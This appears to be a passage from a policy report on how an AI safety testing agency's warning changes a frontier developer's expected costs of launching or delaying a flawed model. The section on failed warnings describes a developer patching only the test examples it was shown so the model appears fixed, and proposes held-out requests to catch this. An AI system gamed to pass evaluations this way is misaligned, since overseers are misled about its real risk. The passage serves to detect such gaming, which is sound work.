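| Audience | Action available | Time needed | Added probability | Profit lost if it acts | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | Pays for the damage from an attack | After launch | 5 points | $400 million | $20 million |
| Commerce Department | Orders the model offline for 18 days | Days | 20 points | $270 million | $54 million |
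| Government buyers | End a $100 million contract | Days to weeks | 20 points | $40 million | $8 million |
| Business customers | Decline to renew | Weeks | 2 points each | $2.9 billion if all leave | $59 million |
| Cloud providers | One drops the model for four weeks | Hours to days | 5 points | $42 million | $2 million |
| Insurers | Double the premium | Next renewal | 7 points | $30 million | $2 million |
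| Investors | Sell shares | Minutes | Likely | Already counted | $0 |
| Press and public | 2% of consumer revenue disappears for three months | Days | 30 points | $27 million | $8 million |
| Legislators and state attorneys general | Letters, then a lawsuit | Days for a letter, years for a judgment | 2 points | $400 million | $8 million |
| Total | | | | | $161 million |

The developer launches on time, because waiting would cost $420 million and avert only $161 million of expected losses. The $161 million assumes the warning is published. If it stays inside the company and the government, only the first three rows count, and they total $82 million, about half as much.

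The business figure is based on the assumptions that companies provide 80% of revenue, the share PitchBook (2026) gave for Anthropic, and that one-year contracts come up for renewal evenly through the year. About $7.3 billion of annual revenue would be up for renewal in the seven weeks before the fix is ready. The table leaves out financial regulators because they would need far longer than three weeks to use their formal powers over a supplier.

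Several of these losses are linked and could easily be counted twice. Anthropic records the full price of sales through Amazon, Microsoft and Google as its own revenue, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. A business that buys Claude through Amazon is therefore already in the business row, so the cloud row should include only customers who wanted to stay but lost access. Investors add no further loss because they would mostly be selling in response to the other losses, and this developer isn't raising money.

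Amazon could appear in three places, as an investor in Anthropic, a seller of Claude, and a supplier to which Anthropic has promised more than $100 billion over a decade, according to Fortune (2026). If Amazon decided to stop selling a model, that would still be one decision with one probability.

### Assumptions that reverse the result

Each row below changes one thing and leaves the other assumptions alone, apart from losses that depend directly on it.

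| Change to the example | Cost to the developer | Expected loss averted | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $420 million | $161 million | Launch on time |
| An order would last 60 days and is 35 points more likely | $420 million | $422 million | Wait, just |
| 11% of renewing businesses would leave, not 2% | $420 million | $424 million | Wait, just |
| The new model adds 5% to revenue, not 20% | $105 million | $119 million | Wait |
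| The warning comes six weeks before launch | $105 million | $112 million | Wait |
| The agency asks for identity checks, not a delay | $42 million | $80 million | Add the checks |

Even a certain 18-day order would not be enough, because the developer would lose $270 million from the order and $107 million from everything else. The developer would also have to fear that officials will be slow to lift the order.

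An agency can control only the factors in the last two rows. With six weeks' notice, the developer would be only one week late, so the same reactions would be enough to change its mind. The identity checks are assumed to reduce the new model's sales by 10% for four weeks and halve the expected losses. They improve safety less than a full fix would, but the developer has a reason to accept them.

Developers sometimes accept larger costs than this model predicts. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to a frontier model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied by January. At the example's rates, six weeks would cost about $630 million in profit. Anthropic may have expected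 a cheaper delay or larger losses from not delaying, or it may have cared about the harm itself.

### Three different launches

An open-weight developer might earn only $10 million a week from its own hosted version of a new model. At the same margin, a four-week delay would cost it $16 million in profit, but few audiences for a warning could threaten even that much of its profit. People who download the model don't pay the developer, and cloud companies that host the files can add filters at no cost to the developer.

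The agency should ask this developer to sell the hosted version first and publish the files after a successful retest. The developer would keep most of its revenue and could still fix any flaw that testers found in the meantime. The agency has to make this request privately and before the upload. Once the files are out, it should warn the companies that host them and the organizations that attackers might target.

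For a developer that gets 10% of its revenue from businesses, the expected loss from business customers falls from $59 million to $7 million. The expected loss from consumers rises from $8 million to $37 million if the public reacts as before, which brings the total to $138 million. But most consumers would have little reason to leave over a flaw that helps attackers harm strangers. If the added probability is 5 points instead of 30, the total is $107 million. An agency would do better to persuade officials who can issue an order than to hope for bad publicity.

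Waiting costs more when a rival is about to launch. If the delay led customers who provide 5% of the new model's annual revenue to switch to the rival for a year, it would add about $270 million in lost profit, bringing the cost of the delay to $690 million. The rival also gives businesses an alternative. If that doubles their chance of leaving, the expected losses rise to about $220 million, still far too little to justify the delay.

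The agency should also test the rival's model. If it has the same flaw, the agency can send both developers the same warning and ask each to wait, which would remove much of the added competitive disadvantage of waiting. The developers should answer separately, because an agreement between competitors about launch dates could break antitrust law. OpenAI faced a milder version of this competitive problem when Fable 5 returned to the market five days into the limited preview of GPT-5.6.

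### Recognizing a failed warning

A developer may respond to a warning by adding a disclaimer without changing the model. To check for this, the agency can give the developer half of the test requests and keep the other half secret. If the success rate on both halves falls from 60% to 5%, the fix probably works. If it falls to 5% on the shared requests but only to 55% on the secret ones, the developer has blocked just the examples it was given. If neither rate changes but the terms of use do, the developer has only shifted the blame.

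Users may also move to a model that is just as risky. Suppose 30% of them leave Model X, which helps with 60% of dangerous requests, for a rival that helps with 55%. The average across Model X's original users falls only from 60% to 58.5%. An agency should test the likely alternatives before it publishes a warning, and then check where users go.

A fall in sales after a warning is weak evidence that customers acted on it. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that companies were worrying about the cost of AI, so some would have cut their spending anyway. The agency should ask a few of the largest customers why they left and whether they gave the developer that reason.

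Finally, an agency may issue a warning mainly to protect itself. Officials who kept quiet about a flaw that attackers later used would face harsh questions, while a needless warning would probably do them little harm. A defensive warning tends to be vague about the version and the remedy, and to go to many people who can't do anything about it. It may also arrive the day before the launch, which proves that the agency knew but leaves nobody time to act.

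When CISA told agencies that some flaws could wait, it took the opposite risk, since attackers might use one of those flaws. An AI testing agency could show similar confidence by saying which of its findings do not justify delaying a release, and by publishing how many of its warnings it has withdrawn.
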